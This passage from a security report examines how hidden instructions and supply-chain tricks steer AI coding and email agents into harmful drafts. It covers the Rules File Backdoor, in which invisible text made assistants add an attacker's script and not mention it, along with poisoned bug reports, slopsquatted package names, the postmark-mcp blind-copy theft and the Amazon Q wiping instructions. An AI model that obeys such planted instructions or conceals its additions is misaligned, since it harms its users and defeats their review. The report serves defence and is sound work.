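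With the rule on, Copilot could not have used the attacker's email, but it also couldn't find bank details that a genuine supplier had emailed. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros suggests limiting the rule to accounts that attackers are likely to target, such as those of executives. The people who pay invoices seem an equally good choice. Neither new control checks the bank account number, so the employee would still have to confirm new bank details with the supplier.

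### Comparing each field with the request

Software can compare every field of a draft with what the user asked for, and highlight any value that came from neither the user nor the address book. In Ruth's example, it would highlight an unknown blind-copy address and a false address under Daniel's name. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a similar check for agents that use a web browser, described in *The Verifiable Action Card*. Their approval card takes the recipient, amount and file from the action about to run, and marks whether each came from the user or from the web page.

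Checking where a value came from isn't enough, because the agent can choose a genuine contact whom the user never mentioned. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to their manager. The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. That address comes from a trusted source, so a check of its origin accepts it. The researchers' program, IntentFlow, applies this rule to fields that determine whom or what an action reaches:

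A value is safe ⇔ the request authorises it AND its source is allowed for that field

IntentFlow works from a list of the recipients, files and other values that the request authorises. A directory translates phrases such as "my manager" into addresses. IntentFlow then converts look-alike characters and other variants to a standard form, traces each value to its source and compares the value with the list.

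In 50 attacks where the wrong value came from trusted material, a check that looked only at each value's origin let all 50 through, while IntentFlow stopped them all. A stricter check, which required every value to appear word for word in the request, also stopped all 50, but it refused 16 of 50 harmless tasks because people often write a name or a description instead of an address.

The main benchmark had 200 attacks. Checking origins alone let 50.5% succeed, and IntentFlow reduced this to 12.0%. With IntentFlow, none of the 134 attacks on recipients, attachments, calendar guests, file paths or server addresses worked. All 24 successful attacks changed an email subject, an event description or the contents of a file, where the program has to allow text that the user didn't dictate. The 12.0% therefore depends heavily on how many such attacks the benchmark contains. IntentFlow also blocked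 4 of 50 difficult but harmless tasks.

These results are probably better than a firm would get in practice. The benchmark supplied the correct reading of each request, identified the injected documents and specified which fields needed the strict check. When the researchers' software had to identify those fields in unfamiliar tools, it missed 25.9% of them. In a separate test on server addresses, IntentFlow allowed only 14 of 30 harmless requests. Asking the user about unclear cases raised this to 28, but the researchers assumed the user always answered correctly.

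The address book needs protection too. *Causality Laundering* (2026) warns that a contact's name can be trustworthy while the email address stored with it came from an outsider. If an agent can save new contacts without asking, an attacker may be able to get an address into the book and have the agent use it later. Ruth should therefore check and approve new contacts and changed addresses separately.

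Replies are harder to handle because a new supplier's address isn't in Ruth's address book and she may never type it. It seems reasonable for the program to highlight the address once, on the first reply. The program can then treat Ruth's request to answer that message as permission to write to its sender, but not to any other address the message contains.

### The blind copy that a tool added

These checks examine the draft before a tool sends it, so they can't stop a malicious tool from changing the message afterwards. That happened in September 2025 with postmark-mcp, a package on the public JavaScript registry npm that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own version on npm before the incident.

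The security firm Koi discovered the malicious code and published its analysis. Someone had copied Postmark's genuine code from GitHub and released it on npm under the same name. The first fifteen versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the package's developer controlled. The copied emails could include password resets, invoices and confidential documents.

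The tool made this change, not an injected model. An agent could fill in every field correctly, and the tool would still add the extra recipient. Koi notes that the agent couldn't detect this and would see only that the email had been sent. Even a complete and accurate preview of the agent's request would have shown no blind copy. Just before the tool runs, IntentFlow checks that the approved request hasn't changed, but here the change came later. The blind copy was never in the draft, so it isn't strictly a hidden payload, but it is a case where what takes effect differs from what the person approved.

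Koi estimated that the package was leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. Koi guessed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which gave about 300 organisations sending 10 to 50 emails a day each. But The Hacker News (2025) puts the total at 1,643 downloads since the developer uploaded the package on 15 September. One organisation can download a package many times, and automated systems download packages too, so Koi's estimate may well be too high. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September, so the package had been on npm for only two days when it began stealing email.

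The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but copies that people had already installed remained on their computers. Koi advised users to uninstall it, search their email logs for the extra recipient and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email. To prevent a similar theft, a firm could route its agents' email through a server that the sending tool can't control. That server could compare the recipients of each outgoing message, including blind copies, with those in the approved draft, and hold the message if they differ.

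## Small code changes that pass tests and review

One added line made postmark-mcp send out copies of its users' email. An attacker can get a line like that into somebody else's program without using invisible characters or look-alike letters. A reviewer can see every character of the change and still approve it, because the harm comes from what the code does when it runs.

Character tricks hide a payload by making the screen show something different from what the computer reads, so a better display exposes them. A flaw can also hide by looking like sensible code. The reviewer then sees exactly what the computer will run, and a display that marks unusual characters won't reveal the flaw. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially made one write files outside its own folder.

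The importer's flaw is a missing check, which a diff can't show. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real pull request that let users supply the identifier of a saved run. Older code, which wasn't in the diff, looked up the run without checking that it belonged to the user's project, so a user could reach another project's data. An automated reviewer blocked the pull request over a different problem, and fixing that problem would not have fixed the missing check.

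### What a passing test shows

A test suite is a set of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with what the developers expect. Most teams run it through continuous integration, a service that builds the program and runs the tests whenever someone updates a pull request. If every test passes, the reviewer sees a green tick beside the change. Some projects then merge the change automatically, without any person reviewing it.

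The tick is good evidence about the inputs in the tests and weak evidence about all the others. Suppose a program reads a customer number from a 32-bit field, which can hold about 4.3 billion different values, and misbehaves for just one of them. If a tester tries 10,000 random values, the chance of hitting the bad one is

P(hit) = 1 − (1 − 1/2³²)^10,000 ≈ 10,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.0000023

or about 2.3 in a million. To have an even chance, the tester would need about three billion tries, which would take five weeks at a thousand a second.

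Developers usually test values such as zero, the largest allowed number and an empty field, because honest mistakes tend to show up there, but an attacker can make the code misbehave on a very different value. A coverage tool, which records the lines that ran during the tests, helps more if the misbehaviour has its own lines, because it shows that no test reached them. It wouldn't help with the document importer, where every line may run in ordinary use.

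Wu and colleagues built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and gave them to six agents, with instructions that never mentioned security. Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the programs worked as instructed. The researchers also replayed an attack against each program. Even the best agent, running Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and withstood the attack in only 25.1% of tasks. These rates don't describe ordinary code, because the researchers chose difficult cases, each with a known security pitfall. But the agents introduced these vulnerabilities without anyone trying to mislead them.

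### Why a planted flaw looks like an accident

A planted flaw is deniable because agents make the same kinds of mistakes by accident. A reviewer who notices a missing check in an agent's draft will probably conclude that the agent forgot it. Chen and colleagues assume that a reviewer can't infer the author's intent, so they recommend treating everything in a pull request as untrusted, including its comments and tests.

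Two large studies looked for insecure code from AI tools in public projects. For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025), Schreiber and Tippe collected files whose comments credited an AI tool, usually ChatGPT, in February 2024. They scanned 7,117 of the files with CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of weakness, and found at least one weakness in 12.1% of them. For *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), Liu, Widyasari and colleagues examined 302,579 git commits that were marked as coming from one of five coding assistants. They found that 5,142 of the commits (1.7%) added at least one insecure pattern.

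The first study counted files and the second counted changes, which may touch only a few lines, so the fall from 12.1% to 1.7% doesn't show that AI code became safer. Neither study compared the code with similar work by people. Liu and colleagues found that the assistants added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. Most of the problems in their study only made the code harder to maintain, and 22.7% of all the problems were still in the latest version of the project.

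Some of these weaknesses become publicly known vulnerabilities. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, which began counting in May 2025, had linked 78 published vulnerabilities to AI-written code by 24 March 2026. The monthly number rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Part of the rise may reflect the growing amount of AI-written code.

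A flaw can have innocent causes other than a forgotten check. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents write less secure code when the surrounding code is insecure. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found nearly identical insecure passages in unrelated projects and suggest that they came from the same models. Even among 675 pull requests about security, Rabbi and Turzo (2026) found familiar weaknesses such as injection flaws and unsafe handling of file paths, as they report in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*.

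Suppose that 170 of every 10,000 changes by an agent contain an accidental flaw, the rate in Liu and colleagues' study, and that one contains a planted flaw. If reviewers notice both kinds equally often, only about one in 171 of the flaws they find will be an attack. Investigating every flaw as an attack would waste a lot of time. But if the team only corrects the code, the planted instruction stays in the bug report or file where the agent found it, and the agent may read it again. A reasonable compromise is to record what the agent reads for each draft and check that record when a flaw affects logins, payments or permissions.

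### Files that reviewers skim

Reviewers have less and less time for each change. Developers and agents made 2.9 billion commits on GitHub in August 2026, up from 1.4 billion in April, according to GitHub figures cited by Chen and colleagues. Reviewers probably save time first on files that are long, repetitive or hard to read.

Generated files are an obvious example of files that hardly anyone reads. A program produces them from other files, as when a build tool makes a compressed copy of a website's code. A team can check such a file without reading it by generating it again from its source and comparing the two copies.

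A lockfile records the exact version of every package a program uses, including the packages that those packages need. Adding one dependency can change hundreds of lines in it, many of them long strings of letters and digits that a person can't judge by eye.

Even a short change to build configuration deserves close review, because its commands run on developers' computers and on the integration server, which may hold access keys. The server may run the changed commands as soon as the pull request opens, before anyone can reject it.

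Reviewers may also skim ordinary code when a diff is very long. A reviewer with twenty minutes to read 3,000 lines has less than half a second per line.

We know little about how often AI tools put insecure code in the files that reviewers skim. Liu and colleagues excluded tests, configuration, built files and copied-in packages to measure the quality of the main code. Schreiber and Tippe also excluded common configuration formats. But Wang and colleagues, who studied the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects from 2022 to 2025, found that AI code was concentrated in tests, documentation and routine glue code, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical configuration. They also found that AI-introduced defects lasted longer when review was shallow.

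### The Rules File Backdoor

Many coding assistants read a rules file, which sets out how a project's code should be written. Teams share these files, and developers download them from public collections. In March 2025, the security firm Pillar Security showed that an attacker could use a rules file to steer the code an assistant writes. Karliner (2025) calls this attack the Rules File Backdoor in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*.

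The file in Pillar's demonstration appeared to contain only instructions to follow good practice when writing web pages, but invisible characters in it held further instructions. When a user asked the code editor Cursor for a simple page, the assistant added a script that loaded from an attacker's site. It didn't mention the script in its reply because the hidden text included an instruction not to. The attack also worked on GitHub Copilot, as SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file* reports.

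The attack hid its instructions with encoding, but the resulting script was in plain view. On a short page, a reviewer could have noticed it and asked what it was for. In a larger change, a line that loads an outside script may look routine, since many websites load several. The rules file can also affect everyone who works on the project. It influences each later session with the assistant, and people who copy the project often copy the file too.

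Pillar reported the risk to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor answered on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and held that position after Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration. GitHub replied on 12 March, the day it received the report, that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

That answer is fair for the script, which the user could see. It is much weaker for the rules file. GitHub's review page didn't show the file's hidden instructions for the assistant, so a careful reviewer could have approved the file with no way of knowing what they were.

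On 1 May, GitHub began warning about files that contain hidden text. This fixes the worst part of the problem for people who view the file on GitHub's website. The warning doesn't remove the text or stop an assistant from reading it, and someone who gets a rules file from a forum may never see the warning. Karliner's timeline, which includes GitHub's change, lists no later change by Cursor. Teams can protect themselves by reviewing rules files as strictly as code and scanning them for invisible characters before an assistant reads them.

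An attacker may not need access to the project's files. In *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) found that crafted bug reports could lead repair agents to write patches that fixed the bug and passed the tests but were vulnerable. With agents running on older models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to 91% of correct patches were vulnerable.

### What static analysis finds

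Static analysis uses a program to check code without running it. A team can easily apply it to every pull request, including some of the files that people skim. It works best on mistakes with a recognisable pattern, such as putting text from a web form straight into a database command.

Static analyzers have had modest results on AI-written code. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two popular ones, CodeQL and Semgrep, with a manual review of 1,080 code samples from GPT-4o, an older model. CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable samples. Semgrep found 54%, but nearly half of its alarms were false. Semgrep rated 60% of the samples as secure, close to the reviewers' 61%, but disagreed with the reviewers on about a third of individual samples. The two repository studies used these same tools for their security counts,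 so their rates could be too high or too low.

The tools can do much worse on flaws from real projects. *Recall Without Discrimination* (Rajan, 2026) cites a test on real Python vulnerabilities in which CodeQL detected 10.8% and another tool, Bandit, detected 5.3%. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Semgrep's free version found none of four known flaws in website plugins, while a language model found three. Custom rules might have improved Semgrep's result. But no general rule can specify that a customer's page should show only that customer's invoices, and code that shows everyone's invoices can be well formed. An attacker can also run the free tools in advance.

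Agents can use a scanner's findings to repair their own drafts. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, tried this with four Claude models, whose first drafts were free of findings only 30.6% to 54.4% of the time. Giving a model the findings along with other security advice cut the number of findings by 29% to 69%. However, 15% to 22% of repairs across the experiments introduced a new kind of finding, so a repaired draft needs another check. The same scanners measured the improvement, so some of it may come from code that avoids their alarms without being safer.

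*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* reports that even a general instruction to follow good security practice helped substantially when agents wrote server programs from scratch. Such an instruction is meant to prevent accidental mistakes, and an injected instruction may override it. But if the agent makes fewer mistakes of its own, a planted flaw becomes harder to dismiss as an accident.

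### Tests for what must not happen

Ordinary tests mostly check that the program does what its users want. A targeted security test tries something forbidden and checks that it is blocked. For example, it might log in as one customer and request another customer's invoice. If the program returns the invoice, the test fails, whether the agent left out the permission check by mistake or an attacker had it removed.

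A security test has to try the attack on the running program. Wu and colleagues found that many tests in an existing collection inspected the text of the code instead, and that a program could sometimes pass by including certain comments. Their experts rewrote the tests.

A person who knows the business's rules should write the security tests and keep them where the agent can't edit them. Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never prevented weaknesses that depended on a policy the instructions hadn't stated, and a test writer who doesn't know the policy will miss them too. If the agent writes the tests in the same draft as the code, both may contain the same wrong assumption, or an attacker may have influenced both.

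Targeted tests don't help much when a single customer number triggers the misbehaviour, because testers don't know which of the 4.3 billion values to try. A reviewer has a better chance of catching it. Code that treats one number differently from all others usually has to contain that number somewhere, and the reviewer can ask why it is there.

### Smaller diffs

Splitting work into small pull requests gives a reviewer time to read each line and makes unrelated changes stand out. A pull request that corrects a date format shouldn't need to alter the build configuration, and such a change is easier to notice among 20 lines than among 2,000.

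In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers 265 real changes that had accidentally introduced security flaws into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The size of the change made little or no difference to how often the reviewers found the flaw. The number of files they had to understand mattered much more. They found about seven in ten flaws whose cause lay in one file, but fewer than four in ten when the cause was spread over five or more. One nine-line change to curl left the program using memory it had already released. All eight AI reviewers reported something in the right file, but four mistook the problem for a memory leak.

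These results may not apply to people, who get tired, and no diff in the study had more than 2,000 changed lines. They suggest that a short diff is not enough for a good review if the reviewer can't see the code it depends on. Agents' changes are often short already. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports that git commits involving AI were smaller and more localised than comparable human ones but needed more changes afterwards.

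Small pull requests can also hide a flaw that depends on two changes, because each change may arrive in a different request and go to a different reviewer. A team can reduce this risk by having one person review related requests together, and by putting changes to lockfiles and build configuration in their own requests, with nothing else to review.

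## Invented and look-alike software packages

A pull request that only adds a dependency can be a single line long. The diff shows the reviewer the package's name and version number but not its code, which may run to thousands of lines. The package usually needs other packages, which need more in turn. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a finding that installing an average JavaScript package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

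Developers get packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An install command names a package, and the package manager downloads whatever the registry holds under that name. A lockfile usually records the download's version and fingerprint so that everyone on the project gets the same code. This prevents later tampering, but if the first download was malicious, everyone gets the same malicious code. Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews first uploads.

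Some packages run code during installation. A coding agent often installs a new dependency while preparing the draft, because it needs the package to run the tests. A malicious package can therefore run the attacker's code on the developer's computer before anyone reviews the pull request. Rejecting the request still protects colleagues, servers and customers, but not the developer.

### Three routes into a draft

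Language models often write package names from memory, and sometimes they produce a plausible name that nobody has registered. An attacker who guesses the name can register it, upload harmful code under it, and wait for an agent to install it. The mistaken name in a draft then becomes a hidden payload. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting, from "slop", a word for careless AI output.

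In typosquatting, an older attack, the attacker registers a near-misspelling of a real package's name, perhaps with two letters swapped or a hyphen missing. This doesn't require look-alike letters from another alphabet. Bagmar and Saraf cite an experiment that counted 45,334 installations of typosquatted packages in two weeks.

An attacker can also plant an instruction in something the agent reads, such as a project's set-up notes, telling it to add a particular package. Only this route needs prompt injection. An agent can invent or misspell a package name without having read anything malicious, and in that case a filter on incoming text won't catch the mistake.

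### The Spracklen study

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of invented package names in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They gave 16 models programming questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They took package names from the install commands in the code and asked each model which packages were necessary. Then they compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

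The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist, and the invented ones had 205,474 different names. The share of invented packages was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones, which anyone can download and run. All three commercial models were OpenAI's and the open models were fairly small, so the comparison was partly between large and small models.

The researchers also took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. This matters to an attacker, who has to register a name before the victim's agent suggests it:

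expected suggestions = number of similar requests × share of answers that contain the name

Registering an invented package name is a waste of an attacker's time if the model suggested it only once by chance, but a name that appears in every answer to a common question will reach everyone who asks that question. The attacker can find such names in advance by asking the same model the question several times.

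Repeating an identical prompt probably overstates how often an invented name recurs, since two developers seldom word a request the same way. Spracklen and colleagues also found that 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models, which would limit how many victims an attacker could reach by registering one name.

### Rates in 2026

The models in the Spracklen study are now outdated. In April 2026, Churilov gave the same questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and checked the names against the live registries in November. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named did not exist. DeepSeek's open model was similar to the others, at 4.8%. The lowest rate was almost the same as the lowest in the Spracklen study, GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, so the improvement was mostly among open models.

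All five models invented the same 104 package names. By Churilov's counts, these names made up about 42% of all mentions of invented packages, so a small set of names recurs across different questions and different companies' models. An attacker can't register all of them, because four belong to a family of names that one organisation controls on npm, and PyPI refuses many others.

Small models still invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some of them small enough to run on a laptop, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Giving the models relevant information from an outside source before they answered cut the rate to 11.5%.

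All these models wrote names without checking them. A coding agent can query the registry, but there is much less evidence on such agents. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave 60 programming tasks to two agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and counted outdated versions rather than invented names. Neither agent chose an outdated Python or JavaScript package, mostly because the install commands they ran looked up the latest version. GitHub Actions has no install command, so both agents relied on memory and chose outdated versions every time. In a small test by Bagmar and Saraf, seven models all worked out the correct name of a package from a project's code, but the package was well known.

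Looking up a package name is a good check as long as nobody has registered the name. The install fails, and the agent sees the error and can correct itself. TrendAI saw this happen with an agent that had made up a name. Once an attacker registers the name, the install succeeds and no error alerts the agent.

Agents also make up other kinds of address. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* that coding assistants often fetched from an invented GitHub address when the user gave only a project's name.

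### Invented names that somebody registered

In the best-known cases, a researcher registered the invented name before an attacker did. Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept suggesting a nonexistent Python package called huggingface-cli, so he registered an empty package under that name. It had over 30,000 downloads in three months, according to DZone, and Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into one of its public projects. Nobody was harmed. As with postmark-mcp, the number of people affected was probably much lower than the number of downloads.

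In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido registered the package name react-codeshift, which combines two real names, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Aikido traces the name to a single git commit containing 47 AI-written "skills", which are instruction files for agents. TechTarget's *Slopsquatting explained* reports that the name reached 237 repositories and that agents were trying to install the package every day. This case was also harmless, but it shows that an invented name can spread by copying. An agent that reads one of these files follows an instruction that nobody wrote to deceive.

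Attackers have also used this method. The npm package unused-imports contained malicious code, and models suggested it in place of the genuine eslint-plugin-unused-imports. Xygeni reports that people kept installing it even after npm had put it under a security hold, but doesn't say what any victim lost. Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, describes a case at the software firm Softjourn, where an agent recommended a package that an attacker had registered under an invented name. Softjourn requires its engineers to check every such suggestion by hand, and the engineer stopped after finding that the repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads.

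AI's role in malicious package campaigns is easy to overstate. In August 2026, Sonatype, which monitors package registries, counted 846 malicious components in one npm campaign. A researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) could not tell whether the attackers had taken the package names from AI models or generated them at random. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes the names as stock terms such as "bigops" combined with other words.

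Attackers do register invented names, but most names stay unclaimed for months. Churilov has the only count that starts from a known list of invented names. About six months later, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one of these packages contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers out. Churilov had accidentally left the list of shared names public during this time, and those names attracted no more registrations than the rest, though the groups were so small that only a large effect would have shown. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had carried malware before the registries removed it.

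### Misspelled names and altered sources

Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations of agent program and model on projects whose set-up files they had altered. The agents corrected obvious misspellings in nearly every run. They had more trouble with names that had a small change in punctuation, such as azurecore for azure-core. Cursor's agent installed these in 28 of 30 runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did. Across all the tests of misspelled names, agents installed the wrong package 91 times. In 68 of those runs they pointed out the problem, but only after the installation, when a real attacker's code could already have run.

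Most of the agents did badly when the name was right but the files directed them to a different registry. Companies often use a second registry for their private packages, so the extra address looks routine. A reviewer who looks up the package on PyPI will find an old, popular and genuine project, but the agent's copy came from the attacker's server, so the reviewer has to check the registry address as well as the name.

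### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer can look up several facts about each package in its registry in a minute or two. An attacker can get around each of these checks, some more easily than others.

| Check | Warning sign | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | the registry has no such package | registers the name |
| Age | the first upload was last week | uploads early and waits, or takes over an old package |
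| Publisher | an unknown account with few packages | steals a trusted maintainer's login |
| Downloads | almost nobody uses the package | downloads it automatically |
| Source link | no repository, or an empty one | links to somebody else's genuine project |

Checking that a package exists is the weakest way to vet it. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four package names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented ones and found all four on PyPI. One of them, tabula, formats text tables and was last updated in 2012. A developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs tabula-py. Because someone can register a name after a model is trained, *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a package as invented if it was first registered too late for the model to have learned about it.

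Checking the package's age and downloads worked at Softjourn because the attacker had been hasty. The Lazarus Group, which robbed Bybit, was more patient with a package called bigmathutils. It released clean versions first and added the malicious code later, and the package had passed 10,000 downloads before anyone flagged it, according to *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026). However, an attacker can't backdate a package's first upload, so passing an age check still takes time.

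Checking the publisher's name helps against throwaway accounts like those in the August campaign, but not against a stolen one. That same month, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Threat Command*, attackers took over the account behind keyv, a package with over 600 million downloads in the previous month, and used stolen logins to spread to other packages. Keyv would have passed all five checks. npm's Trusted Publishing feature ties a package's releases to a particular code repository, but Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that a flaw in it exposed more than 1,500 packages.

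The publisher also fills in the source link, so it proves little by itself. It is better to start from the genuine project's website and see which package name it gives, although Alibaba's mistake shows that even a real company's instructions can be wrong. A reviewer can also ask why the change needs a new package at all, a question that doesn't depend on anything the attacker controls.

### Approved lists, waiting periods and scanners

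A firm can restrict its agents to packages on an approved list. This blocks invented names, misspellings and unfamiliar packages named in planted instructions, if somebody examines each package before adding it. Spracklen and colleagues call such lists "blunt and reactive" because they need constant updating. That seems worth the effort for a company whose programs use a few hundred packages, but it would frustrate a research team that tries new ones every week. A list of names alone would also have let in the malicious versions of keyv, so the list should include version numbers.

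A waiting period blocks any version that is less than, say, a week old. It works best against a hijacked popular package, because many people install it and someone soon notices. Bagmar and Saraf mention malicious versions of the package LiteLLM that were downloaded over 119,000 times in under three hours. A firm that waited a day could have avoided them if the registry had removed them by then. Waiting helps less against an obscure package under an invented name, which can go unnoticed for months, and it does not help against bigmathutils.

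A waiting period also delays security fixes. Sharma and colleagues built a tool, YUL, that blocks every version except the newest, so a firm could not combine it with a waiting period without making exceptions. Letting urgent fixes through after a person has checked them seems a reasonable compromise.

Install-time scanners block packages that match a database of known malware. They are inexpensive and need no judgement from the reviewer, but they miss malware that nobody has reported yet. The attackers in the August campaign varied their code from package to package, which weakens scanners that look for exact matches. Turning off installation scripts is a sensible extra precaution, but The Hacker News reports that those packages came with instructions to load them in a program, and that loading them was enough to start the malicious code.

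Bagmar and Saraf wrote a broader check that inspects a package's name, age, source and known vulnerabilities before the install command runs. It stopped 10 of their 11 attacks. The one it missed was an error message suggesting a real but unrelated package, which every agent in the study refused to install. The check wrongly flagged only 5 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages. However, they tested it on the attacks they had designed it for, and it doesn't cover every way of installing a package.

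Any such check has to block the installation itself, because an agent may not believe a warning. YUL recommended versions newer than DeepSeek's training data, and in 11 runs DeepSeek suspected that the message was a prompt injection.

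## What the disclosed incidents show

Researchers staged most of the attacks on drafts described so far, using accounts and data they controlled. That leaves open whether anyone has lost data or money because a person approved a draft that an attacker had steered. A disclosed case shows this only if it passes four tests:

1. Injected instructions steered the agent.
2. The agent produced a draft.
3. A person approved the draft.
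4. Harm followed outside a test.

A researcher's demonstration shows that an attack works under conditions the researcher chose. If the vendor then patches its product, we know that the flaw was real, but not whether anyone else had found it. Only an attack on people who hadn't agreed to it can show that someone has used the flaw outside research.

No case known by early December 2026 clearly passes all four tests. The table applies them to seven cases from earlier sections and two new ones. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant, and Amazon released a version of it in July 2025 containing an outsider's harmful instructions. ICML is a machine-learning conference whose organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out for review in 2026.

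| Case | Kind of evidence | Injection steered the agent | Agent produced a draft | Person approved it | Harm outside a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | demonstration, patched | yes | no | no | none known |
| Superhuman | demonstration, patched | yes | no | no | none known |
| Claude for Excel | demonstration, warning added | yes | yes | yes, in the test | none known |
| Ramp | demonstration, patched | yes | no | no | none known |
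| postmark-mcp | in the wild | no | probably, in some cases | unknown | yes |
| Rules File Backdoor | demonstration | yes | yes | left to the user | none known |
| GlassWorm | in the wild | no | no | mostly bypassed | yes |
| Amazon Q Developer | in the wild | probably not | no | probably not | none known |
| ICML reviews | planted by organisers | yes | yes | yes | penalties, but no attacker |

Among the demonstrations, the one involving Claude for Excel comes closest to the attack this report covers, because the user approved the harmful edit. The attackers behind postmark-mcp and GlassWorm did real damage, but they did not need to steer anyone's agent.

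### The Amazon Q Developer extension

Amazon Q Developer is available as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. On 23 July 2025, 404 Media reported in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* that a public release of the extension contained instructions for an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

The attacker used an automatic build to steal the access token for the extension's repository. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains that its build service could run code from a stranger's pull request, and that such code could read the token from the server's memory (AWS, 2025). According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token had wider permissions than it should have, so the attacker could add code directly.

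Zenity's *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses public GitHub records to trace what followed. On the evening of Sunday 13 July, the attacker added the harmful instructions to a file. Twenty minutes later, they changed the packaging script to fetch that file only when building the public release, so tests ran without it. The second git commit had the same message as a genuine one by another user. Amazon released the altered version, 1.84.0, on 17 July and a clean one about 31 hours later.

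No agent drafted the change in this break-in, and probably no person approved it. AWS says the token let the attacker bypass review, and the release process then included the code automatically. Matt Moore of the security firm Chainguard called the case a credential leak, with AI as "the bait". Corey Quinn, an AWS commentator quoted by The Stack, described it as a pull request that "got merged", which would make it a failure of human review. The attacker had spoken of a pull request in late June, but Zenity found no trace of one from the attacker's account.

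People disagree about whether the instructions ever reached an agent. AWS inspected the code and found that a syntax error stopped it from running. SC Media reports that the attacker said the error was deliberate, a warning to see whether Amazon would admit its bad security. But The Stack writes that the faulty prompt could be seen executing on customers' computers.

AWS found that a syntax error stopped the code from running. Anyone with a copy of version 1.84.0 can check for the error, so this finding deserves more weight than an ordinary assurance. Quinn argues that Amazon couldn't know that nobody was harmed, because the agent was told to record its deletions only on the computer it was wiping, and Amazon can't search its customers' computers. That objection would be strong if the code could run. Michael Bargury of Zenity asks whether the attacker or others used the same weakness to make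 undisclosed changes, and AWS's finding doesn't answer that question.

### Planted phrases in conference reviews

The nearest match to the full chain has no attacker in it. Some of the people who reviewed papers for ICML in 2026 had agreed not to use language models. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how the organisers checked. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF for a model to use both phrases in its review. The number of possible pairs is

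170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

so a review that contained the right pair almost certainly came from a model that had read the instruction. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person also checked every match.

The conference found planted phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, from 506 people. These reviewers had given the paper to a model and submitted its text under their own names. The conference removed the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers.

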